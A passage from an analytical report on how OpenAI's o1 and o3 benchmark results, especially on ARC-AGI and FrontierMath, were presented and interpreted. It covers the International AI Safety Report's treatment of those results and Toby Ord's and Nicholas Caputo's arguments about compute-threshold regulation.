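Earlier that month, ARC Prize (2024) had used the same kind of evidence to argue in the other direction. Its post on the year's contest results described SB 1047 as rooted in the belief that ever larger models would lead to AGI, and said Newsom was right to veto it because AGI still needed new ideas. It counted o1 among the first systems to go beyond making models larger.

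### What the 87.5% cost

ARC Prize tested o3-preview on its 100 semi-private puzzles at two settings that OpenAI chose. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times the compute. On the 400 public puzzles, the same change raised the score from 82.8% to 91.5%.

The extra compute therefore raised the score by about 12 points and cut the failures on the semi-private set roughly in half. It went into more attempts rather than longer ones, since dividing the tokens ARC Prize reported by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings. ARC Prize did not describe how OpenAI turned many attempts into one answer, but outside experts assumed that it took the most common one.

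The price has changed twice, although the number of tokens has not. ARC Prize had no official price for o3, so it borrowed the price of another OpenAI model each time:

| Price ARC Prize used | Per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 samples | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | not published (about $3,400 at this rate) |
| March 2025, from o1-pro | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
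| December 2025, from o3-pro | $80 | about $27 | $4,560 |

The figures for March are calculated from a row of ARC Prize's cost table that seems to have been left at the old price. ARC Prize first put the cost of the 400 public puzzles at $6,677 with 6 samples. Its table now shows ten times that, although 111 million tokens at $80 per million would cost about $8,900. These prices don't show what the run cost OpenAI.

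At the latest price, the larger run cost about $453,000 more than the smaller one and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

Frazier and colleagues gave o3's cost as "$17–20 per task", the published price of the 6-sample run, which scored 75.7%. A reader who applied that price to the headline score of 87.5% would have underestimated the cost by a factor of about 170. Frazier and colleagues did give both scores and called the cost high.

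### The comparison with 5%

Frazier and colleagues called 5% the "previous state-of-the-art score", but it was GPT-4o's score, not the best in the field. ARC Prize had correctly used it to show how slowly OpenAI's GPT models had improved, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

Other systems had scored far higher before o3-preview did:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% |
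| o1-preview | 18% |
| o1 at its high setting | 32% |
| o1 pro | about 50% |
| Jeremy Berman's entry on ARC Prize's public leaderboard | 53.6% |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% |

The scores for o1 and o1 pro come from a list by Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, that Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reprinted on the day of the announcement. Knoop did not say which set of puzzles these scores are for, and his figure for o1-preview, 21%, is its score on the easier public set. The other scores are for the semi-private set.

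OpenAI's own models had therefore gone from 5% to about 50% before o3. This very fast progress supports the essay's claim that AI was not on a plateau, but it does not fit the essay's picture of a barrier that held until o3 broke it. Compared with the best earlier system, o3-preview gained 22 points with 6 samples and 34 with 1,024, rather than the 82 points the essay's comparison implies.

Contest entrants had also made progress with small budgets. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best score on the contest's fully private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. François Chollet, who created the test, wrote in ARC Prize's report on o3 that a large ensemble of these low-compute entries, combining their answers, could score 81%. No single entrant had a system that good. The 81% also comes from a different set of puzzles, and ARC Prize suspected that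 its sets differed in difficulty. Even so, the figure suggests that existing methods could together solve most of the test. Teams using brute-force search had solved 49% of the private puzzles in 2020.

There is a case for comparing o3 with GPT-4o anyway, because both are general-purpose models, whereas Berman and the contest entrants built their systems for these puzzles. But OpenAI trained o3-preview on some of the puzzles and gave it at least six attempts, while GPT-4o had one. Nobody has separated the effects of the better model, the training on puzzles and the extra attempts.

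### Did o3 beat humans?

The essay's 85% figure for human performance is an estimate of the average person's score, based partly on the training puzzles, which are meant to be easier than the ones o3-preview faced. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. o3-preview's score is above the estimate for average people and about ten points below those two people's scores.

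The 2.5-point lead over the average is also too small to mean much, because a score near 87.5% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of about 3 points. Even with 1,024 samples, o3-preview failed about 9% of the public puzzles, and ARC Prize described the ones it failed as straightforward for humans. ARC Prize wrote in its report that o3 was "arguably approaching human-level performance" on the test, a more careful claim than the essay's.

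### What ARC Prize made of the result

Chollet agreed with the Lawfare essay about the size of the advance. He called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would have to change. He expected the cost to fall quickly and told readers to plan for these abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". Anyone who accepts this assessment has a reason to want governments to prepare.

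In the same report he wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet". He predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version then in preparation, even with high compute, while a smart person with no training would score over 95%. The essay quoted his praise and acknowledged that o3 had not met his standard for AGI, which is met when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI. It did not mention his forecast or that o3 had been trained on ARC-AGI puzzles.

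Frazier and colleagues also presented Chollet's speculation about o3 as a factual account of what OpenAI had built. Chollet guessed that o3 searches among possible chains of thought, perhaps with another model judging them, and said that outsiders "can only speculate" about how it works. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who writes Interconnects, thought the guess was wrong. He argued that the token counts made sense if o3 simply wrote long answers and took a vote, and that the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had scaled up the method behind o1.

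Lambert's account would support the essay better, because other companies could reproduce o3 sooner if it needed no new invention. Chollet's account weakens the suggestion that such systems might soon improve themselves. He thought o3 depended on chains of thought labelled by human experts, and could not learn to produce and judge its own solutions the way the game-playing program AlphaZero does.

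### Was it fair to train on the puzzles?

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set (300 of 400 puzzles). ARC Prize's post the following April described this as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", and The Decoder repeated the phrase. Taken literally, the phrase would include puzzles meant for testing, but the December description is more specific, and nobody has reported that OpenAI had the semi-private puzzles.

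The rules allowed OpenAI to train o3 on the training puzzles, which exist for that purpose, and the leading contest entrants did the same. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the result's harshest critics, accepted that OpenAI had followed the rules. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he objected that the launch video gave the average listener the impression that o3 had taken the test without preparation, as a person would, and that Altman's remark that OpenAI had not "targeted" the test added to the confusion.

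People disagreed about how much o3's training on ARC-AGI puzzles mattered. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a post on LessWrong, argued that other models had not had this training, so comparing scores without a caveat was misleading. It also argued that a system close to AGI should work out how to do such puzzles without people arranging practice for it. The opposing view in the discussion was that progress in machine learning usually involves different data and a changed method, so there was no special reason to discount this result.

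Testing the same model without the puzzle training would have helped settle the question. Marcus reported that Chollet publicly agreed such a test would have been best. ARC Prize had not run one when it published the result, and the model OpenAI later sold as o3 was a different one.

### The o3 that people could use

In April 2025 ARC Prize tested the released o3 on both versions of the test:

| Setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
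|---|---|---|
| o3, low reasoning | 41% | 1.9% |
| o3, medium reasoning | 53% | 2.9% |
| o3, high reasoning | not scored | not scored |

At the high setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned against using that figure because the puzzles the model finished first tended to be easier. Seven answers were also missing at the medium setting, and the medium score counts them as wrong.

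The released o3 differed from the December model. It ran with less inference compute and had no direct training on ARC-AGI, although its other training text probably included some of the published puzzles. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* added that the released model was smaller.

Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, took the gap as a reason not to trust OpenAI's demonstrations until outsiders have checked them. "Doesn't replicate" is not quite right, since a failed replication would need the same model at the same setting. ARC Prize ran the December test on its own puzzles, and that result still stands for the model it tested. Marcus also noted that MIT researchers had reached 61% months earlier, while allowing that the measures might differ. They probably did, since ARC Prize's leaderboard gives an entry involving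 MIT 62.8% on the public puzzles but 47.5% on the semi-private ones, where the released o3 scored 53%.

He was right about what customers got. The essay described abilities that existed in one unreleased configuration, which cost thousands of dollars per puzzle to reach the headline score. The model on sale four months later did about as well on ARC-AGI-1 as Berman's system had in 2024, but without software made for the puzzles. ARC Prize put it well above the roughly 30% where ordinary reasoning systems had levelled off.

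### The same problem with FrontierMath

Frazier and colleagues did not cite FrontierMath, but others used it as further evidence of o3's improvement. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, is a set of several hundred very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. In the launch video, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that every model on the market scored under 2% and OpenAI had seen o3 score over 25% internally with "aggressive test-time compute settings".

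Epoch AI tested the released o3 on 18 April 2025, and it scored around 10%. Crouse (2025) used the result in *OpenAI’s o3* to argue that AI benchmarks need closer scrutiny. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that OpenAI explained the score by saying it had tuned the released model for speed.

Chen had mentioned the heavy compute, so the 25% figure was not plainly false. But outsiders had no way to check it in December, and OpenAI's relationship to the benchmark was unusual. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, and admitted that it had not made the relationship clear enough. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that OpenAI had many of the problems and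 solutions before it announced o3. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI was holding back some problems to test models independently.

Nothing here shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. A weaker model with less compute could account for the whole gap. Still, OpenAI had seen many of the questions, paid for them and graded its own model's answers, and the agreement meant to protect the result was unwritten. The ARC-AGI score is better evidence, because ARC Prize wrote the puzzles and ran the test.

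### The best arguments on each side

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has built her own tests of abstract reasoning, wrote the most in-depth critique. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, published the day after the announcement, she called o3's performance "quite amazing" but asked what the score measured. Chollet had designed the puzzles to be solvable with almost no training on them, using only a few examples of each rule and preferably little computation. o3-preview had practised on 300 puzzles and made up to 1,024 attempts at each test puzzle. Mitchell first called this "brute-force compute", then withdrew the phrase because the model chooses its attempts intelligently.

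Mitchell's more important question was whether o3 had learned general ideas or something narrower that happens to solve these grid puzzles. She compared it with a neural network that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well. When researchers moved the player's paddle up by a few pixels, the network did much worse, so it had apparently never learned what a paddle was. Mitchell wanted o3 tested on altered versions of the puzzles and on the same concepts outside grids. She also thought that 100 puzzles were too few for strong conclusions.

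In the Lawfare essay, Frazier and colleagues moved from o3's success on unfamiliar puzzles to a general ability to "handle novel situations", and then to disruption of the labour market. Both steps fail if o3's skill did not carry over to other kinds of task.

Marcus (2024) also argued, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, that passing ARC-AGI may be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. He wrote that OpenAI had demonstrated o3 on mathematics, programming and puzzles, for which a developer can generate large amounts of practice material in advance, but not on open-ended problems. He added that nobody outside the company had tested o3 across different kinds of problem.

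Lambert had the strongest reply, although he wrote before most of these criticisms appeared. He accepted that the result was expensive, that o3 failed some very easy puzzles, and that ordinary customers would not get the 1,024-sample version for a long time. But he was impressed by the speed of progress. OpenAI had announced o3 only three months after o1, with large gains in programming and mathematics as well as on ARC-AGI, and as late as June people had expected ARC-AGI to remain extremely hard. If the method was simple and could still improve, the price and quality of the December version mattered less than the next few versions.

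### The scores in late 2026

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was much faster than the April 2025 results suggested. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores for models added in October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
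|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

The first two versions of the test are nearly solved. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% to nearly 96% in nineteen months, and at least seven companies now have a model that beats o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Frazier and colleagues correctly predicted rapid progress, falling costs and wide diffusion. Lambert was right to look at the rate of improvement. Marcus was right that the released o3 fell short of the demonstration, but anyone who took that as a sign of a lasting limit was proved wrong within a year.

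ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, gives some support to Mitchell. It replaces the grid puzzles with small games whose rules and goal a player has to discover by acting. Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score very well on the grids and almost nothing on the games, so a model can master ARC-AGI-1 and most of ARC-AGI-2 without the more general ability that the essay inferred from o3's score. The leading models have both abilities, so the limit was not permanent, but a high score on the grids alone would not have shown whether a model had the more general one.

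Scores still depend on the setup. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, explains the difference, and states that Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

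ARC Prize called Astra a step-function change, as it had called o3, and again declined to call the model AGI. It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. By the standard Chollet set in December 2024, AGI arrives when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is still looking for such tasks, and is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

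## The International AI Safety Report and o3

On 29 January 2025, five weeks after the Lawfare essay, the first full *International AI Safety Report* presented o3 to governments. The report reviewed the science on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how people might reduce the risks. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047 the summer before, chaired it. It covered only evidence that had appeared before 5 December 2024. OpenAI announced o3 fifteen days later, so Bengio (2025) added his own note on the model before the main text.

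### Who wrote it and for whom

The International AI Safety Report began in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 30 nations agreed to produce a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, says in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) that the reports of the UN's climate panel inspired the project.

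The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) followed an interim edition published in May 2024. Its 96 contributing experts included advisers nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Companies that reviewed it included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but OpenAI is not on the list of reviewers. The UK's AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat, and the UK government stated on its page for the report that no government or company had influenced the content.

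The experts' job was to inform policy, so they recommend no specific policies and leave policymakers to decide how much caution an uncertain risk deserves. Saunders, Anthropic and the Lawfare article had all used o1 or o3 to support requests to lawmakers, but Bengio's note makes no such request.

### What the experts made of o1

OpenAI released the full o1 on the day the experts stopped taking in evidence. What they wrote about it therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's September announcement and on tests of o1-preview. Four of their statements can be compared with the published results:

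| Statement | How it compares |
|---|---|
| o1 scored 83% and GPT-4o 13% on qualifying exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad | Correct, and a fair comparison, but the exam was the AIME and both scores are votes among 64 samples |
| o1-preview scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, matching experts with a PhD | It matched OpenAI's figure for experts, but the experts who checked the questions scored 81.2% |
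| o1 performed at the 89th percentile of human competitors on Codeforces | Correct, in contests that OpenAI simulated |
| General-purpose systems had reached medal level at a recent computer science olympiad | Wrong under contest rules, where o1-ioi finished four points short of bronze |

The International AI Safety Report cited OpenAI for the olympiad claim. The 96 experts who reviewed the report did not catch the mistake, which was much the same as one Saunders had made in the Senate.

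The experts also reported that o1-preview's accuracy on primary-school word problems fell by 17.5% when researchers added obviously irrelevant sentences. Some researchers took this as a sign that such models do not really reason, though the experts noted that opinion was mixed.

In its chapter on future capabilities, the January International AI Safety Report attributed recent improvements primarily to more pretraining compute and data, and to better algorithms. But it credited the gains in science and programming since May 2024 to inference scaling, such as having models write longer chains of thought. It called this a "potentially more effective" way to scale, and a possible substitute if pretraining stopped producing gains. It still expected that, if trends continued, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 would use about 100 times the compute of the largest in 2023.

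The two statements are compatible if "recent" means several years in one and several months in the other. A reader could quote either one to support an argument.

### What Bengio wrote about o3

In a note about a page long, Bengio wrote that o3's early results were significantly stronger than any earlier model's on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and that on some tests it beat "many (but not all) human experts". He called its result on ARC-AGI, an abstract reasoning test, a breakthrough that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently.

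The note's scores appear only in a chart of results on five benchmarks: GPQA, AIME, ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and SWE-bench. According to the caption, o3 had not been released, and some recent models, including o3, benefited from more computation at test time and from better scaffolding, which is software built around a model to help it with a task.

The report gives more detail about o3's results than many commentators did, but it leaves out most of the test conditions, including the 1,024 samples per puzzle behind the top ARC-AGI score and the model's training on public puzzles. It also omits OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.

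Some of this was hard to know in January, and nobody could have known that the released o3 would score much lower on both ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. But ARC Prize's post on the result, which the chart's caption lists as a source, gives the number of samples and the extra compute they took, and describes the training on puzzles. Officials who read only Bengio's note would have learned that o3 used more computing, but not that the increase was vast.

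Bengio, a leading researcher, said he was surprised. This is useful evidence for the capability-leap argument, which depends on a rise larger than people expected. But the main text makes the surprise look smaller, because the experts had already listed ARC-AGI among the hard tests on which some general-purpose systems performed well before o3 existed.

### What he inferred

Bengio concluded from o3's results that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate" and that inference scaling may help overcome earlier limits. He acknowledged that inference scaling makes models more expensive to use, but pointed to DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down. He also thought the results made it more urgent to understand how much AI was speeding up AI companies' own research.

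The evidence for fast progress is stronger than the evidence for accelerating progress. o3's mathematics scores continued o1's trend, using ten times as much reinforcement learning compute. That pace can last only while companies keep multiplying the compute. The best argument for acceleration is that OpenAI announced o3 three months after o1.

Inference scaling also explains only part of o3's performance, and Bengio did not mention RL. With only 6 samples per puzzle, o3-preview had beaten every earlier system on ARC-AGI by a wide margin. Each sample included a very long chain of thought, but the model could use it because OpenAI had trained it to.

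Bengio was more careful about risk. He wrote that earlier gains in science and programming had produced new evidence of cyber and biological risks, so the trends behind o3 "could have profound implications". The experts had reported an example, in which one major AI company raised its rating of biological risk from "low" to "medium", as OpenAI did with o1. But Bengio wrote that nobody had evidence of o3's real-world effects, or information that could confirm or rule out major new risks from it. The Lawfare article had discussed the same results and gone on to discuss disruption of the labour market.

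### The evidence dilemma

Bengio connected o3 to a problem that the experts call the "evidence dilemma". AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, so governments often have to decide before they have much scientific evidence. They can go wrong in either direction:

1. If they act early on thin evidence, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary.
2. If they wait for strong evidence, a risk may arrive before society is ready, or when it is too late to reduce it. The experts give sudden leaps in capability, and in the risks that come with them, as an example of how this could happen.

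The International AI Safety Report gives cheating at school and university with general-purpose AI as an example of a risk that emerged in a leap, going from negligible to widespread within a year. A legislature that needed two years to write a law and bring it into force would leave people without rules for two years if it started once such a harm was widespread. Even if it started at the first sign, the rules would come a year after the harm became widespread.

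o3 did not give rise to the dilemma, which the experts had described before OpenAI announced the model. Bengio added o3 as an illustration, and a footnote to the passage on the dilemma sends readers to his note. It is a good illustration of how little warning there can be, since test scores rose sharply between the end of the writing and publication less than two months later. But the dilemma is about risks, and o3 was a leap in test scores. The cheating example is stronger on this point because it concerns something that people actually did with AI.

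The experts say that acting too early may be useless, while acting too late may be an irreversible mistake. During the fight over SB 1047, Dean Ball had argued that early rules could also do damage, by burdening start-ups or pushing governments to monitor how people use AI. The experts chose not to discuss how regulation might affect the speed of AI development, so their comparison leaves out much of that damage. A reader who shares Ball's worries could accept that the dilemma exists and still prefer to wait.

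The experts list some ways to make the dilemma less severe. Governments and companies can build early warning systems, decide in advance which safeguards to bring in only if new evidence of a risk appears, or require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The experts do not choose among these options. California's expert advisers later took up some of the report's language.

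All of these options need tests that people can trust, and the experts were pessimistic about the tests available. They described an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests were not yet thorough enough for the frameworks that relied on them. Users had found ways around o1's safety training within days of its release, and some companies had given outside testers only a few days with a new model. o3 adds a difficulty that the experts did not spell out. A safeguard that applies once a model reaches a certain score needs a rule about how much computing the tester may use, because the same model can reach that score with 1,024 samples and fall short with 6.

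Bengio came closest to a demand in his note when he called it an urgent priority for researchers to produce evidence, in the coming weeks and months, on what o3's trends meant for safety and security.

### How the account changed by October 2025

Bengio soon concluded that a yearly report was too slow. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first of two shorter updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covering changes in capabilities and risks since January. The update discusses "reasoning models" as a group and does not name o1 or o3, because several companies were by then building such models.

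The explanation for recent progress had become much firmer:

| Where | What the writers credited |
|---|---|
| January 2025, main text | Mainly more pretraining compute and data and better algorithms, with inference scaling behind recent gains in science and programming |
| January 2025, Bengio's note | Inference scaling, which "may help overcome previous limitations" |
| October 2025, introduction | Primarily training in step-by-step reasoning and methods applied at inference, "rather than simply training larger models" |
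| October 2025, main text | "In significant part" new post-training methods and more computing during use, while pretraining "still remains important" |

Between January and October the claim changed from a possibility to an explanation, and RL, which Bengio had left out of his note, became central to it. This change was reasonable because DeepSeek had published its method and training costs, and other companies had built reasoning models too. The evidence was no longer limited to one company's demonstration of a model the public could not use.

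The body of the update is more weakly worded than its introduction and is the better guide. Bengio and colleagues report there that the four largest training runs so far all produced models published in 2025. Companies were therefore building larger models in the same year the gains appeared. Their judgement that post-training mattered more does not come from an experiment that held pretraining fixed. A policymaker who read only the introduction could easily conclude that pretraining no longer mattered.

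The update also included some of the evidence about practical use that Bengio had found missing in January. The best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, had risen from under 5% to about 26%, and several models had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. But in a simulation of a small software firm, the best AI agents completed only 30% of 175 workplace tasks. One study found that reasoning models' scores could fall by as much as 65% when testers rephrased the questions. According to Transformer's article on the update, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, signs of real-world impact were growing mainly in fields where solutions are easy to verify. Developers can also use RL most easily in those fields, because it requires a reliable way to score answers.

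Bengio and colleagues still described the evidence on biological risk as limited and contested, but companies had changed how they responded to it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent because it could not rule out that they could help a novice make a biological weapon. Both companies faced the evidence dilemma and chose to act early, under policies that they had written themselves and could change.

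A month later, a further update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, followed in February 2026. In it, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such measures were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law. They also warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If so, safeguards that depend on new evidence may come into force too late, leaving governments that chose them to resolve the dilemma with less protection than they expected.

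### Government bodies that named o1

In their joint foreword to the January report, Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, and Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, wrote that the capabilities of advanced AI had continued to grow, but they did not mention o1 or o3. Bengio's note on o3 comes two pages later.

Two government testing bodies, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI), did name o1. NIST, the US standards agency that housed US AISI, announced in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* that the two institutes had tested o1 together before its release. Their joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) opens with a disclaimer and a section on the limits of the results. UK AISI dates its own announcement to 18 December 2024, two days before OpenAI presented o3.

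The two institutes were testing o1, not citing it as a reason for a law, but their work is relevant to the compute thresholds. They examined the model even though outside estimates put it well below the 10^26 operations at which Biden's executive order required companies to report. The exercise also shows a practical limit of testing as an answer to the evidence dilemma. The institutes tested o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December, but the public announcement of the tests came 13 days after customers had begun to use the model.

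## Toby Ord and Nicholas Caputo on rules based on training compute

In early 2025 Toby Ord and Nicholas Caputo, both of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, separately warned, citing o1 and o3, that compute thresholds might soon miss important models. Dean Ball had given the same warning after o1 and concluded that regulating models in advance might not work at all, but Ord and Caputo wanted to repair the rules. Much of their writing is about what regulators should measure once the size of a pretraining run is no longer informative enough.

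### Ord on deployment and training

In an essay that Forethought published on 13 February 2025, Ord distinguished between two uses of extra inference compute because they have very different effects on governance. Developers can use it at deployment to let the finished model think longer for each customer, as OpenAI did with o1. They can also use it during training, by running a model at great length internally and teaching the next model with its best output.

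For deployment he offers a rule of thumb, which counts compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = pretraining orders + 0.7 × inference orders

If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and then runs it with 10,000 times the normal inference compute, the extra inference adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude. The model should then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27 in his own example. Ord puts the plausible range for the 0.7 figure at 0.5 to 1, which would place the same model anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

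Ord expected this to happen first on a few important tasks, because a user can afford 100,000 times the compute for one problem but not for everything. He acknowledged that many methods stop improving long before that point. As evidence that developers were overcoming this limit, he cited o3's use of 10,000 times as much compute on ARC-AGI as o1-mini. But o3 and o1-mini are different models with different training. The two settings of o3-preview differed in compute by a factor of only 172, and OpenAI's AIME chart for o1 covers a hundredfold range. Each shows one model making use of about two orders of magnitude more compute, compared with four in Ord's example.

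He drew several other consequences from heavy spending at deployment:

- **First human-level systems.** Once a developer has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run a great many copies, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei put in the millions. If each copy needs 100 times the compute, the developer can run only 1% as many. The first systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people. Ord thought this would give researchers time to study them, and political leaders time to see them, before they changed the economy.
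- **Open-weight models.** Anyone can download these, but users would have to pay for the inference. The models would therefore be less useful, and would spread dangerous abilities less.
- **Data centres.** A training run works best with all its chips in one place, while a company can spread inference over many sites. Governments would find it harder to track frontier models by watching the largest data centres. They would also lose some of the leverage that comes from approving power plants.

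Spending inside training could reverse much of this. Ord's model for it is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go:

1. The program used its current network to search through thousands of possible moves and replies, which made it much stronger and much slower.
2. It played 25,000 games against itself this way, and DeepMind's method then trained the network to predict the choices of the slow version.
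3. The improved network guided the next round of search, and the cycle began again.

After 40 days, the program with search had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network alone, without search, reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Researchers call this cycle iterated distillation and amplification. If it worked for language models, a developer could use reasoning that takes a lot of compute to train a model that answers well without it. Such a model would be easy to copy, and a leak would be dangerous, so Ord's reasons for expecting a slow start and for expecting open weights to matter less would no longer apply.

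The EU threshold would count this compute because developers use it in training. Ord worried that a company could improve a model a great deal without anyone outside knowing, because the Act requires oversight only when the company puts the model on the market. He therefore favoured making companies disclose what their systems can do now and what they plan next. Watching data centres might not help much either. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (July 2025) notes that the machines in an RL run need to exchange updates less often, which makes the work easier to distribute. It also recommends that regulators include inference in any measure they use to estimate performance.

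### What Ord changed by October

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Heim and Koessler had written their defence of thresholds, published a revised version in October 2025. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, kept the structure of his essay but softened its claims:

| Subject | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of deployment scaling on threshold rules | would "derail" them | would "potentially undermine" them |
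| Section heading on thresholds | "Breaking the strategy" | "Complicate the strategy" |
| Importance of open-weight models | lower | "somewhat" lower |
| Caption to the o3 chart | a factor of 10,000 "without hitting a plateau" | gains "across three orders of magnitude" |
| Level where pretraining might stall | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |

Both versions describe the same mechanism and use the same example of a 10^24 model that performs like a 10^27 one, but Ord changed his conclusion. In October he wrote that weaker links between training compute and dangerous abilities do "not necessarily imply that compute thresholds should be abandoned". He argued that models with a lot of training compute also gain from longer thinking, so the most capable models will probably still be heavily trained ones. He added that the gains from inference level off, often after a few orders of magnitude. If they do, his example,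 which needs four orders of magnitude more inference, is close to the limit or past it.

Ord also reconsidered theft and misuse. In February he had argued that stolen weights would be worth less because the thief would still have to pay for inference. *Scaling inference*, a forum post from the month before, had similarly argued that terrorists would struggle to afford much output. In October Ord added an exception for a thief who wants only a few answers, such as information needed to obtain a biological weapon. For that thief, inference scaling makes more models good enough. The price of o3-preview supports the exception. Even at its most expensive setting, the model cost about $4,560 per puzzle, which a small group with a few questions could pay.

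The remedies also changed. In February Ord objected to counting deployment compute towards a threshold because regulators would then be judging how people use a model, whereas a threshold is meant to pick out models that are dangerous in themselves. The October version leaves out this objection. It proposes that regulators test models with the amount of inference users could give them, and suggests thresholds that depend on the results. Both versions consider a double threshold, which would cover any model above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and models above 10^24 whose post-training lets them benefit from long thinking. Ord concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

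Ord also became more cautious about training. He wrote that nobody had yet seen a company make iterated distillation and amplification work for language models, which "should give pause".

### Caputo's pretraining frontier

Caputo was concerned more with how many companies would be able to build a model than with how capable one model could become. His "pretraining frontier" is the highest level of ability that developers can reach by scaling pretraining alone, with the data and other resources they have. Leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens of text out of an estimated world supply of 300 trillion, but companies were reportedly already running into trouble.

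If that ceiling holds for a while, Caputo expects the leading companies to have less need for chips to scale up pretraining. Chips would become easier to get, other companies would build models at the ceiling, and everyone would look for a way past it. Regulators would then have more companies to watch and less idea of which will make the next advance. They would lose what made thresholds attractive, which Caputo calls legibility and efficiency.

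o1 and o3 support only part of this story. They suggested that progress was possible beyond the ceiling, but Caputo saw that they might also bring back scaling in a new form, with inference compute or machine-written training data as the scarce input. In that case rich companies would keep their lead. He thought some company would probably restore regular, rapid progress, and could not predict when.

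Later events only partly fit his predictions. DeepSeek matched o1 on mathematics within months, and many companies soon had reasoning models, as he expected. But pretraining did not hit a ceiling. By October 2025, Bengio and colleagues had reported that the four largest training runs to date had all produced models published that year.

### His reading of Article 51

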